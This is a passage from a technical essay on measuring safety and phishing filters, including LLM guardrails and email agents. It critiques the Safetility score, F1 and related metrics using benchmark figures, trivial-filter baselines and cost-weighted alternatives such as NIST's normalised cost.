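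| Configuration | Recall | FPR | τ = 1% | τ = 5% | τ = 10% | τ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, trap-aggressive | 96.7% | 5.0% | 0.03% | 46.8% | 90.7% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.2, trap-sender-match | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, sender-URL-match | 93.7% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 70.0% | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, trap-sender-match | 94.3% | 5.2% | 0.02% | 40.1% | 85.7% | 88.8% |
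| Gemini 3 Flash, trap-sender-match | 88.0% | 0.7% | 66.3% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

GPT-5.2 takes the lead when the tolerance level, τ, is lowered to about 8.4%. It still leads at 5%, where Grok loses almost half its score. At 1%, which is closer to the email industry's level, Gemini 3 Flash is far ahead of the other four models, although it is last at 10%.

The filters are the same in every column. A reader who sees only "90.7%" can't tell that the figure would be 46.8% under a tolerance level many companies would still find generous.

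### Four configurations out of 110

Litvak counts four configurations as attractive for deployment, the first four rows of the table, which have a Safetility above 85%. That number depends on τ, because lowering τ lowers every score. At a τ of 5%, only GPT-5.2 stays above 85%, and at 1% none does. At 20%, at least six are above 85%, with the addition of Gemini 3 Flash (96.4% recall, 7.6% FPR) and GPT-4o-mini under a prompt that warns of attackers who register their own domains.

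It depends just as much on the 85% cutoff, which does not follow from the formula. With a 70% cutoff, at least eight configurations would qualify, including one each for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 3.2.

The 85% cut also excludes any filter with a recall below 92.2% (the square root of 85%), even if it never blocks a legitimate email. A filter with perfect recall passes with an FPR of up to 7.1%. Litvak lists the best configuration for each of the 11 models, and eight of these fall below 85%. Litvak presents the count of four as a result of penalising false positives, but six of the eight have a recall under 92.2% and would have failed even with no false positives. One of the six is Llama 4 Scout, with 85.5% recall and a 1.9% FPR.

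Virus Bulletin and Litvak would judge Rspamd's premium version differently. It caught 93.0% of spam and blocked 0.17% of legitimate email. Virus Bulletin gave it a score of 92.1, well below the passing mark. Its Safetility would be 86.4%, high enough to add it to Litvak's four.

Three of those four are within about two points of the cut. With 1,000 phishing emails in the test, chance alone can move a recall of 93.4% by about 1.5 points either way, and the Safetility by nearly 3. A new sample of similar emails could easily give a count of two or five. Virus Bulletin had the same problem with its old three-level award system. As products improved, the thresholds drew so close together that a product's level depended almost more on luck than on real differences, and the company dropped the system in 2010.

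The configurations that failed badly would still fail under any plausible choice of τ, because even the lowest average FPR among the six core prompts is 23%. Litvak's broad point that few of the tested combinations were fit for use still holds. The exact number, four, does not deserve much weight, and Litvak also warns that those four lose between 32 and 69 points of recall on phishing emails whose sender and link share a domain.

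### Above the tolerance level

Once the FPR is well past τ, Safetility is close to zero for every filter, so it barely distinguishes bad filters from much worse ones. Across the core prompts, GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 catch almost the same share of phishing emails (94.7% and 94.6%), but GPT-5.2 blocks 51.7% of legitimate emails and Claude Haiku blocks 81.2%. Litvak's table lists both Safetility scores as "<0.1%". The exact scores, 0.024% and 0.003%, rank the two correctly, but the difference is lost in rounding. Their net effectiveness scores differ by 30 points.

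This matters little to someone choosing a filter to install now, who should reject both, but it matters to someone trying to repair one. Suppose a team has a filter with 95% recall and a 60% FPR and gets the FPR down to 30% without losing any recall. This halves the number of legitimate emails blocked, but Safetility rises only from 0.01% to 0.4%, which would look flat on a chart of weekly progress. Raising Grok's recall from 96.7% to 97.0% would increase its score by more.

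The score can also rank filters oddly when FPR is far above τ. There, it is roughly proportional to recall² divided by FPR⁵, so a 1% relative rise in FPR cancels a 2.5% relative rise in recall. On average, the balanced prompt's recall is 25 points higher than the efficiency-first prompt's and its FPR only 4 points higher, yet both have a Safetility of 0.2% in Litvak's table. Few people would consider the two prompts equally good, even if they would deploy neither.

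Safetility removes some of the misleading ties that net effectiveness produces, but filters on either side of the drop can still nearly tie. In its best configuration, Gemini 2.5 Flash has 81.9% recall, a 0.6% FPR and a Safetility of 67.1%. GPT-4o-mini, with the prompt about attacker-registered domains, has 95.7% recall, an 8.2% FPR and a Safetility of 66.8%. On 10,000 emails at a 1% base rate, Gemini catches 82 phishing emails and blocks 59 legitimate ones, while GPT-4o-mini catches 96 and blocks 812.

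### What a cut-off encourages

Public services have long used hard cut-offs. In the early 2000s the English health service rated ambulance services on whether they reached 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and hospitals on whether emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe how such targets push performance towards the threshold, because those who fall short have to improve and those who already do better have a reason to slip back. Recorded ambulance times clustered at eight minutes and hospital stays at four hours. Some of this clustering came from false reporting. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" late arrivals to make them punctual, and that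 many staff felt that saving a patient after 8.01 minutes counted as a failure. But the targets also brought real gains, since the corrections added at most 6 percentage points to a service's results, while performance improved by up to 20. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the four-hour target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and reduced mortality by 14%.

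Safetility gives developers a similar reason to let a filter's FPR rise, though only to about half the tolerance level. For example, a hypothetical filter with recall = FPR^0.05 has a recall of 79.4% at an FPR of 1%, 85.7% at 4.6% and 89.1% at 10%. Its Safetility at these settings is 63.1%, 72.0% and 39.7%. The maximum is at 4.6%, so a developer running the filter at 1% would raise the score by lowering the decision threshold until the filter blocked more than four times as much legitimate email. At a 1% base rate, it would block about 57 more legitimate emails for each additional phishing email it caught.

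The penalty does give a developer whose filter has a 10% false-positive rate a strong incentive to lower it, as Litvak intended. But the incentive fades at a rate most email users would still find intolerable.

### Letting users set their own tolerance

Litvak answers objections to setting τ at 10% by saying that this value suits email phishing and that organisations should set τ from their own costs. Fraud prevention may need a much lower value, and a team of analysts sorting threat reports may accept a higher one.

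This does repair the worst of the leniency. With τ at 1%, the imagined filter's best setting has an FPR of 0.46% instead of 4.6%. Choosing τ takes some care, because it is easy to read "tolerance level" as the highest acceptable FPR. It is really the FPR at which half the score has gone, and a filter with perfect recall at that level ties with one that has 70.7% recall and no false positives. A team can instead decide how much of the score a certain FPR should remove. If an FPR of f should remove a share p, then:

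τ = f × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/5)

For an FPR of 1% to take a tenth off the score, τ must be about 1.55%.

Changing τ moves the curve without altering its shape. A false-positive rate of half τ always lowers the score by only 3%. With τ at 1.55% and 100,000 emails, of which 1% are phishing, a filter could block about 770 legitimate emails and lose only that 3%. Scores for false-positive rates far above τ are still bunched near zero, and recall is still squared. The formula also does not include the base rate, so a team that moves its filter to a channel with a tenth as many attacks has to work out a new τ by hand or accept the same score for a much lower precision.

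A team with a firm limit on the false-positive rate could discard every filter above it and rank the rest by recall. This is simpler to explain and avoids the arbitrary exponent, but it ignores differences in false-positive rate among the remaining filters.

If everyone chooses their own τ, published scores are also no longer comparable. A Safetility of 86% at a τ of 5% describes a different filter from one of 86% at a τ of 10%, and a vendor who picks τ after seeing the results can put either Grok or GPT-5.2 first. To prevent that, evaluators would have to fix τ before running the test and report it with every score.

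## Testing a score on filters that do no work

Fixing τ in advance stops a vendor from choosing the winner, but it doesn't show whether the score is trustworthy. One way to check, without a test set or a model, is to calculate the score of trivial filters, which ignore their input. It is enough to try one that blocks everything, one that blocks nothing, and one that blocks a random share q of the items. If any of them scores well, a high score is not evidence that a filter can tell harmful items from harmless ones.

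Gilbert applied this check in 1884, when he pointed out that Finley would have been more accurate if he had never forecast a tornado. Finley would have made 51 mistakes instead of 95. According to Murphy, Gilbert saw a "serious fallacy" in treating forecasts of a tornado and forecasts of no tornado as equally difficult when tornadoes are so rare.

Gilbert then tried a score that ignores correct forecasts of "no tornado". It divides the number of correct tornado forecasts by the number of occasions when Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred. Finley scores 28/123, or 22.8%, and never forecasting a tornado scores zero. Gilbert was not satisfied with this score either, because it depends on how common the event is. The same formula gives 96.6% when applied to Finley's "no tornado" forecasts.

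That complaint also applies to scoring safety filters by F1, because F1 is Gilbert's ratio on a different scale. If the ratio is v, F1 is 2v/(1 + v), so the two always rank filters in the same order.

### What each score gives a trivial filter

Five more scores are in common use besides net effectiveness and Safetility. With b again standing for the base rate, their formulas are:

- Accuracy: recall × b + (1 − FPR) × (1 − b).
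- Balanced accuracy: (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2.
- F1, in counts: twice the number of harmful items blocked, divided by the sum of all blocked items and all harmful items.
- The harmonic mean of recall and 1 − FPR: 2 × recall × (1 − FPR) / (recall + 1 − FPR).
- The smaller of recall and 1 − FPR.

The last two penalise a filter that does well on only one of the two rates. HiveTrace's *Methodology*, which explains a public leaderboard of filters, uses the harmonic mean for each test set so that "the weaker side pulls the score down". cdot65's *Metrics & Evaluation* documents a tool that rewrites a topic filter's description in up to 20 rounds and keeps the version whose smaller rate is highest.

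A trivial filter treats harmful and harmless items alike, so its recall equals its FPR. Both are 100% if it blocks everything, zero if it blocks nothing, and q on average if it blocks at random. Putting these into the formulas gives:

| Score | Blocks everything | Blocks nothing | Blocks a random share q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | b | 1 − b | qb + (1 − q)(1 − b) |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
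| Net effectiveness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 2b/(1 + b) | 0 | 2bq/(b + q) |
| Harmonic mean of recall and 1 − FPR | 0 | 0 | 2q(1 − q) |
| Smaller of recall and 1 − FPR | 0 | 0 | q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller |
| Safetility (τ = 10%) | 0.001% | 0 | q²/(1 + (q/τ)⁵) |

Only balanced accuracy and net effectiveness give every trivial filter the same score. Accuracy is higher for a filter that blocks nothing when attacks are rare, and for one that blocks everything when they are common. The harmonic mean and the smaller rate give both of these filters zero, as users of those scores intend, but give 50% to a filter that decides by coin flip.

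A real filter can score below that coin flip. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, ran 35 openly released filters through one test program. One of the test sets holds 945 Russian chatbot replies, 61 of them harmful. On these, Meta's Llama-Guard-4-12B has a recall of 31% and an FPR of 5%. Its other scores follow from those rates:

| Score | Best trivial filter | Its score | Llama-Guard-4-12B |
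|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Blocks nothing | 93.5% | 91% |
| Balanced accuracy | Any | 50% | 63% |
| Net effectiveness | Any | 0 | +26 |
| F1 | Blocks everything | 12% | 30% |
| Harmonic mean of recall and 1 − FPR | Blocks half at random | 50% | 47% |
| Smaller of recall and 1 − FPR | Blocks half at random | 50% | 31% |
| Safetility | Blocks 9.2% at random | 0.5% | 9% |

Llama Guard is about six times as likely to block a harmful reply as a harmless one, so it clearly has some ability to tell the two apart, even though it misses most harmful replies. On three of the seven scores, it still ranks below a filter with no such ability. The coin flip would block about 442 harmless replies, ten times as many as Llama Guard.

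This matters less for cdot65's tool, which stops when the smaller rate reaches 90%, far above what a coin flip can get. It matters more when scores are low. The filter that ranks first overall among the 35 has a harmonic mean of 45% on XSafety, a public safety benchmark. A reader who assumes that a useless filter scores 50%, as it does on balanced accuracy, would misread that figure, because a filter with real skill can have a harmonic mean below 50%.

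### Why F1 favours blocking everything

A filter that blocks everything has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the base rate, b, because it blocks the whole test set. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is then 2b/(1 + b), which is 2% at a base rate of 1%, 18% at 10%, 67% at 50% and 95% at 90%.

On realistic traffic, then, F1 exposes the trivial filter well enough. The trouble comes from test sets, whose makers often include as many harmful items as harmless ones, or more. Comparing the formula for F1 with 2b/(1 + b) shows what a filter must do to beat blocking everything:

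recall > b + (1 − b) × FPR

On a balanced test set, a filter that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7%. A filter with a 5% FPR needs a recall above 52.5% to beat that. If it catches half the attacks, its F1 is 64.5%, slightly below that of the filter that flags everything, though its net effectiveness (recall minus FPR) is +45. If 90% of the test items are harmful, even a filter with no false positives has to catch more than 90% of the attacks to get a higher F1 than one that flags everything.

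Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a stronger result. Suppose a filter has no information about which items are harmful, so the only choice left is how many to block. If the test set has a harmful items and the filter blocks c items at random, it catches c × b of them on average. Its expected F1 is therefore:

2 × c × b / (a + c)

Doubling c doubles the top of this fraction but less than doubles the bottom, because a stays fixed. Expected F1 therefore rises as the filter blocks more items, and is highest when it blocks all of them. This holds at any base rate above zero, so tuning a useless filter for F1 leads to blocking everything, even when only one item in a thousand is an attack.

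The same effect appears in filters that have some skill. Lipton and colleagues show that if a filter's suspicion scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. A strong filter that can reach an F1 of 90% therefore maximizes F1 by blocking items that are at least 45% likely to be harmful, while a weak one that can reach only 40% does so by blocking items that are at least 20% likely to be harmful. The worse a filter is at telling harmful items from harmless ones, the lower the threshold that maximizes its F1.

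Lipton and colleagues considered a system that tags biomedical articles with 26,853 subject labels. If the system loses the features that predict a rare label, applying that label frequently maximises the average F1 over labels. They call this "far from desirable". Similarly, if a safety filter can't recognise a kind of harm, blocking anything that might conceivably belong to it maximises F1.

### Three over-blocking filters at the top of XSafety

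Oblakov and colleagues found this fault in practice. On the English part of XSafety, four of the 35 filters blocked at least 95% of the harmless items. Three of those four have the highest F1 scores in the whole comparison:

| Filter | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 96.0 | 100% |
| Second highest | 73.0 | 97.5% |
| Third highest | 71.7 | 100% |
| Best of the 31 filters with an FPR below 95% | 67.5 | below 95% |

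The fourth over-blocking filter has an F1 of only 56.2, also at an FPR of 100%.

With an FPR of 100%, this filter could reach an F1 of 96.0 only if at least 92.3% of the items it judged were harmful. At that FPR, F1 equals 2x/(1 + x), where x is recall times the base rate (the share of items that are harmful). An F1 of 96.0 requires x to be 0.923, and since recall can't exceed 1, the base rate must be at least 0.923. A filter that blocked every item would therefore score at least 96.0 on the same test set.

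The third-highest result is an F1 of 71.7 at an FPR of 100%, which gives an x of 0.559. If this filter judged much the same items as the first, its recall is at most about 61%, so it lets through at least about four in ten harmful items while blocking every harmless one. Its net effectiveness is then about −39 at best, which is worse than random, and reversing each of its verdicts would make it a fairly useful filter. Yet its F1 is higher than those of 31 filters that don't block nearly all harmless items.

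Oblakov and colleagues report an F1 of 62.1 and a harmonic mean of 59.0% on XSafety for their filter, HiveTraceGuard-Pro. Together, these figures imply a recall of about 45% and an FPR of about 16%. That is a mediocre result, but the filter's net effectiveness is around +30. Even so, its F1 is almost ten points lower than that of the filter with reversed verdicts.

The harmonic mean of recall and 1 − FPR is zero for any filter with an FPR of 100%. Oblakov and colleagues use this mean for their overall ranking, so these filters' F1 on XSafety does not improve their position in it.

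A filter doesn't have to be near these extremes to keep a high F1. On a balanced set of Russian replies about non-violent crime, HiveTraceGuard-Pro catches every harmful reply but blocks 37.3% of the harmless ones, and its F1 is still 84.3%. Oblakov and colleagues point out that this over-blocking shows up in the FPR rather than in F1.

### Tests that contain only attacks

As the base rate approaches 100%, so does the F1 of a filter that blocks everything. Seven of the 19 groups of tests in the 35-filter comparison contain no harmless items (a base rate of 100%), so a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect result on each of them.

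On a test set that contains only attacks, any filter that blocks at least one item has 100% precision, because there is nothing harmless to block by mistake. F1 then reduces to 2 × recall / (1 + recall), which is always at least as high as recall. This score appears to account for false positives but depends only on recall. A filter that catches half the attacks gets an F1 of 67%.

Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian dialogues and tested HiveTraceGuard-Pro on them once, after the filter was final. Every user message in the set is an attack. The filter caught 91.0% of them, which gives an F1 of 95.3%, but the paper warns that an "always-unsafe classifier" would have scored perfectly. The dialogues also contain chatbot replies, 71 of them harmless, and the filter blocked 40 of those, an FPR of 56%. These replies are an unusually hard case because most of them continue a role-play that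 the attacker began. The F1 doesn't reflect these false positives because it covers only the user messages.

Accuracy has the same problem. Wu, Wang and Liao (2025), in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, describe a defence that asks suspicious users leading questions to draw out their intentions. They chose to measure it by the Defense Efficacy Rate because that score covers both blocking attacks and letting benign prompts pass. The score is the number of correct decisions divided by the number of requests, which is accuracy. Their system scored 98.05%, against 19.96% for GPT-4o's own safeguards. But the test set has "no safe input", as they acknowledge, so the score is only recall, and a system that refused every request would have scored 100%. They call their results preliminary and promise fuller experiments, but their abstract describes the system as preserving benign users' experience,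 which this test could not measure.

Net effectiveness, balanced accuracy, the harmonic mean of recall and 1 − FPR, and Safetility all require an FPR, so nobody can compute them on an attack-only set. This is an advantage because readers can see from a blank cell in a results table that something is missing. HiveTrace's leaderboard reports only recall for such sets, which is also clear as long as the column is labeled "recall".

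### Random blocking under Safetility

With τ at 10%, Safetility passes the test that F1 fails, because a filter that blocks everything scores 0.001%. A filter that blocks at random with probability q scores q²/(1 + (q/τ)⁵). This score rises with q at first, because the FPR penalty is very small when q is far below τ. It peaks where (q/τ)⁵ = 2/3, which gives a score of 0.51% at q = 9.2%.

In Litvak's benchmark, the baseline prompt has the highest Safetility of the six core prompts, at 0.5%, and the other five have 0.2% or less. An agent that blocked 9.2% of email at random would tie with the baseline prompt, even though it would catch only 9% of phishing emails and the baseline prompt catches 57%. The random agent would also beat the other five prompts, and it would score higher than six of the 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and both Claude models, do on average over the six prompts.

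In Safetility's defense, all these scores are close to zero, and nobody should deploy any of the configurations. Litvak's threshold for an attractive configuration is 85%, and no trivial filter comes close. The random filter also blocks 9% of legitimate email, compared with 23% for the baseline prompt, so an office that cares mainly about lost email might well prefer it.

But that office should prefer to have no filter at all, and Safetility gives blocking nothing a score of zero, below random blocking. If a miss is as bad as some fixed number of wrongly blocked emails, the expected harm from random blocking changes in a straight line as q goes from 0 to 100%. The least harmful choice is therefore to block either nothing or everything, unless that number makes every q equally harmful. No fixed number can justify Safetility's peak at 9.2%, or the peak at 50% that the harmonic mean and the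 smaller of the two rates share.

Small Safetility scores are best treated as noise. Random blocking can score up to about 0.51 × τ², so its maximum score rises from 0.5% to 2% if a team doubles τ from 10% to 20%. Differences below that level don't show whether a filter can recognise an attack.

### Equitability

In weather forecasting, Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy (1992) called a score equitable if it met two conditions. It must give every random or constant forecast the same expected value, usually zero. It must also be a weighted sum of the four cells in the table of outcomes, with weights that may depend on the base rate but on nothing else about the results. *Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) reports that the only scores that meet both conditions are Peirce's, which is recall minus FPR, and linear rescalings of it such as balanced accuracy.

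Hogan and colleagues explain why the first condition matters even to someone who only wants a correct ranking. If one forecaster says "yes" at random 10% of the time, another does so 90% of the time, and a score favours the second, then a third forecaster who says "yes" 10% of the time with some skill will beat the first but may still lose to the second. This error occurs easily with F1. On a balanced set, blocking 90% of items at random gives an F1 of 64%, while a filter that blocks only 10% of items, nine-tenths of them harmful, has an F1 of 30%.

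Equitability means only that a trivial filter scores zero on average, and on a small test set luck can move its score well away from zero. For a coin flip, the standard deviation of net effectiveness is half the square root of (1/H + 1/S), where H and S are the numbers of harmful and harmless items. With 1,000 of each, as in Litvak's benchmark, that is 2.2 points. On the 945 Russian replies it is 6.6 points, because only 61 are harmful. A coin flip would score above +13 or below −13 there about one time in 20, so a score of +10 doesn't show that a filter does better than chance. Llama Guard's +26 is well outside that range.

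Passing this test also guarantees little about how a score treats filters that have some skill. Hogan and colleagues note that a guesser can't gain under an equitable score by changing forecasts at random, but that skilled forecasters might still gain this way under some equitable scores. Under net effectiveness they can't. If a filter blocks a random share q of the items it would otherwise let through, its score is multiplied by 1 − q, so random blocking always lowers a positive score. Random blocking can raise F1, however, and any filter with an F1 below 2b/(1 + b) would score higher if it blocked everything.

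Requiring a score to rate blocking everything and blocking nothing equally has a drawback. At a 1% base rate, blocking everything makes 99 times as many mistakes as blocking nothing. A weighted sum of the two errors can therefore rate them equally only if it counts a miss as 99 times as bad as a wrongly blocked message, which is the weighting implied by net effectiveness. A team that thinks a miss is ten times as bad would do almost ten times as much harm by blocking everything as by blocking nothing, so it has no reason to want a score that rates the two equally.

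Hogan and colleagues would keep the first condition and drop the second, which allows scores that are not weighted sums. They also show how to rescale an inequitable score so that guessing has the same expected value whatever the share of "yes" forecasts. Rescaling does not fix a bad score, though. In 1888 Doolittle, the early critic of Peirce's score, corrected Finley's accuracy for chance, which lowered it from 96.6% to 35.5%, and then rejected the result. Doolittle wrote that averages of two such different kinds of forecast were already worthless, and that removing the effect of chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

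### Dividing by the cost of the best trivial filter

Another remedy is to let trivial filters have different scores and compare other filters with the best of them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this in its speaker recognition tests, which have run since 1996 (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*). A system must decide whether a particular person is speaking in a recording. Like a safety filter, it can miss a target or raise a false alarm.

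NIST (2010) sets out the calculation. The evaluator first states the cost of a miss, the cost of a false alarm and the share of targets to expect in use. In the terms of a safety filter, the expected cost per item is:

cost = miss cost × b × (1 − recall) + false-alarm cost × (1 − b) × FPR

NIST then divides this by the lowest cost achievable "without processing the input data", by always accepting or always rejecting. For a filter, the divisor is the smaller of miss cost × b (blocking nothing) and false-alarm cost × (1 − b) (blocking everything). A perfect system scores 0, and the better of the two trivial systems scores 1. A system that scores above 1 does more harm than that trivial system.

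In its older settings, NIST made a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm and set the share of targets at 1%. Those numbers would be plausible for an email filter too. They reduce the normalised cost to (1 − recall) + 9.9 × FPR, which gives the following results for some of Litvak's agents:

| Filter | Recall | FPR | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, trap-sender-match | 88.0% | 0.7% | 0.19 |
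| GPT-5.2, trap-sender-match | 93.4% | 2.0% | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, trap-aggressive | 96.7% | 5.0% | 0.53 |
| Blocks nothing | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Blocks 9.2% at random | 9.2% | 9.2% | 1.82 |
| Baseline prompt, average | 57% | 23% | 2.71 |
| Security-first prompt, average | 93% | 57% | 5.71 |
| Blocks everything | 100% | 100% | 9.90 |

With these weights, all six core prompts do worse on average than no filter. The same prompts score between +19 and +40 on net effectiveness, which could easily be mistaken for moderate success.

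Dividing by a constant doesn't change the ranking, so the order depends entirely on the stated costs and base rate. For its main test in 2010, NIST gave the two errors equal costs and set the share of targets at 0.1%. Under those settings, even a filter that catches every attack needs an FPR of about 0.1% or lower to do as well as blocking nothing. NIST kept equal costs for a 2020 challenge but raised the share to 5%. The share describes the intended use, and NIST warns in the 2010 plan that it is "definitely not the same" as the share of targets in the test recordings. An evaluator of safety filters can likewise measure recall and FPR on a balanced test set and then calculate the cost at a realistic base rate.

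NIST also reports two normalised costs for each system. One uses the system's actual decisions, and the other uses the best threshold that could have been chosen in hindsight. The hindsight cost can't exceed 1, because a threshold set high or low enough makes any system flag everything or nothing. If a filter's actual cost is 2.7 and its hindsight cost is 0.4, its suspicion scores are useful but its threshold is in the wrong place. If the hindsight cost is close to 1, moving the threshold won't make the filter useful.

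If a missed tornado and a false alarm are equally bad, Finley's forecasts have a normalised cost of 95/51, or 1.86, and Gilbert's criticism stands. But the forecasts caught 28 tornadoes and raised 72 false alarms, so they are better than never warning if a missed tornado is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. They are also better than always warning unless a miss is more than about 116 times as bad. Between those limits, Finley's forecasts are better than any trivial alternative, even though they are less accurate than never warning.

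## Setting the price of a wrongly blocked item

NIST states the cost of each error before its tests begin, and a team choosing a safety filter can do the same. Recall and FPR come from a test, the base rate b comes from the traffic, and the two costs come from somebody's judgment. Only the ratio of the costs affects a ranking, so it is simplest to count everything in wrong blocks. If one miss is as bad as K wrong blocks, NIST's formula for the expected cost per item becomes:

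expected cost = K × b × (1 − recall) + (1 − b) × FPR

K is an exchange rate like the ones buried in net effectiveness and Safetility, except that someone has to write it down.

Few evaluations of safety filters set a price on a wrongly blocked item. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines the chance of a miss, the chance of a wrong block and the delay that a filter adds to each reply. It argues that lowering one of these raises another, but it sets no price on any of them and uses a weighted F1 as its main score. The delay would be easy to add to the formula as a fixed penalty per item, which would not change the best threshold but could change whether a slow filter is better than none.

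### One detector, three thresholds

Suppose a detector gives every item a suspicion score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless items and 2.5 for harmful ones. This is a good detector, with an AUROC of 0.96. Suppose also that one item in a hundred is harmful and that a miss is as bad as ten wrong blocks.

If the filter blocks every item that scores above t, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve lying below z, then:

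FPR = 1 − Φ(t)

recall = 1 − Φ(t − 2.5)

Net effectiveness peaks at t = 1.25, where the two curves cross. Safetility, with τ at 10%, peaks at about 1.57, which has to be found numerically. Expected cost is lowest where the harmful curve is (1 − b)/(b × K) times as high as the harmless one, which here is 9.9 times. The ratio of the harmful curve's height to the harmless curve's is e^(2.5t − 3.125), and setting it equal to 9.9 gives t = (ln 9.9 + 3.125)/2.5, or about 2.17.

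The table gives the results for 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful. Costs are in wrong blocks and come from unrounded figures.

| Threshold that is best for | FPR | Recall | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net effectiveness | 10.6% | 89.4% | 10.6 | 1,046 | 1,152 |
| Safetility | 5.8% | 82.4% | 17.6 | 577 | 753 |
| Expected cost | 1.5% | 63.0% | 37.0 | 150 | 519 |
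| No filter | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |

A team that chooses the threshold with the highest net effectiveness, +79, would do better to switch the filter off. At that threshold, the filter catches 89 harmful items, which count as much as 894 wrong blocks, but it makes 1,046 wrong blocks. The threshold that minimises the total harm from missed items and wrong blocks lets through more than a third of the harmful items. It scores only +62 on net effectiveness, and 40% on Safetility against a possible 64%, so it would look poor on a leaderboard that used either score.

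If a miss is instead as bad as 99 wrong blocks and nothing else changes, the required ratio of heights falls to 1. The curves have equal heights where they cross, at 1.25, and net effectiveness picks exactly that threshold. The total harm, measured in wrong blocks, is 2,092 at that threshold, 2,320 at Safetility's, 3,808 at the one that was best when a miss was as bad as ten wrong blocks, and 9,900 with no filter. Safetility's threshold does the least harm when a miss is as bad as about 45 wrong blocks, but nobody chose that ratio.

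The base rate matters as much as the price. If a miss counts as much as ten wrong blocks and one item in eleven is harmful, the threshold that maximises net effectiveness again gives the lowest weighted total of errors. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* represents both inputs on the ROC plot, where points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. In the notation used here, the line's slope is (1 − b)/(b × K), which is 9.9 in the first version of the example and 1 in the second. The best threshold is where the highest such line touches the curve.

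### Spam filters and the price of deleted mail

In *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000), Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues based the penalty for blocking a legitimate message on what happens to it afterwards. If the filter deletes the message, they treated the loss as equal to letting 999 spam messages through. If the filter returns it and asks the sender to post it again to a private address, they set the penalty at 9 spam messages, since the sender has some extra work. If nobody minds that extra work, the penalty drops to 1. In the first two cases, wrongly blocking a message counts for more than missing one, the reverse of the phishing example, because most spam is only a nuisance.

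The total cost ratio is the cost without a filter divided by the cost with one, so a value below 1 means the filter does harm. The test corpus held 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The best version of the filter had a ratio of 5.66 when the price of a wrongly blocked message was set at 1, and 3.94 when it was set at 9.

At a weight of 999, the simplest version of the filter had 74% recall, 99.4% precision and a ratio of 0.23. Those figures imply that it blocked about two of the 2,412 legitimate messages, enough to make it four times as bad as no filter. Its net effectiveness score would still be about +74. Accuracy with the same weighting also hides the problem, because the filter's 99.912% looks high even though having no filter scores 99.980%.

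Another version blocked no legitimate mail and reached 2.86, but only when it used exactly 300 words as evidence. Androutsopoulos and colleagues doubted that anyone could reliably choose the right number of words in practice, and concluded that the filter was unfit for a system that deletes what it blocks. A later study, *Stacking classifiers for anti-spam filtering of e-mail*, left out the weight of 999 because results there were unstable. That is understandable, but it omits the case in which a wrong block does the most harm. The results are unstable because the verdict depends on two messages, and a much larger sample of legitimate mail would reduce the problem.

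A second test, in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000), ran the keyword patterns that came with Microsoft Outlook 2000 on one researcher's own mail. The patterns caught 255 of 481 spam messages and blocked 13 of 618 legitimate ones, which gives 53% recall and 95% precision. If the price of blocking a legitimate message is set at 9 missed spam messages, the total cost is 343, compared with 481 without the patterns. At a price of 999 the total cost is 13,213, so using the patterns is far worse than having no filter.

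### Asking for a threshold instead of a price

Most people find it hard to say how many lost invoices equal one stolen password. Medical statisticians get round this by asking how likely a disease must be before a patient would want treatment. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, give the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. At exactly 20% he is indifferent, so four chances of an unnecessary biopsy balance one chance of a missed cancer. For him a missed cancer is four times as bad. In general, someone who would act at probability p has an exchange rate of:

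K = (1 − p)/p

An administrator can answer the same question about email: how likely must phishing be before the agent should block a message without asking anyone? An answer of 50% means that missing a phishing message is as bad as blocking a legitimate one, 9% means it is about ten times as bad, and 1% means it is 99 times as bad.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use this reasoning in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* to argue against choosing thresholds by the Youden index, the medical name for net effectiveness. Maximising the index amounts to acting whenever the probability of disease exceeds its prevalence. For a filter at a 1% base rate, that means blocking any message with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, which few administrators would want.

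Estimating both costs in dollars gives a rough check on K. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a wrongly blocked email costs $5 of staff time, a compromised account costs $50,000, and between one in a thousand and one in a hundred missed phishing emails leads to a compromise. A miss then costs between $50 and $500, which is 10 to 100 times as much as a wrongly blocked email, so K lies between 10 and 100. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the chance of a compromise, so more research on that chance would help.

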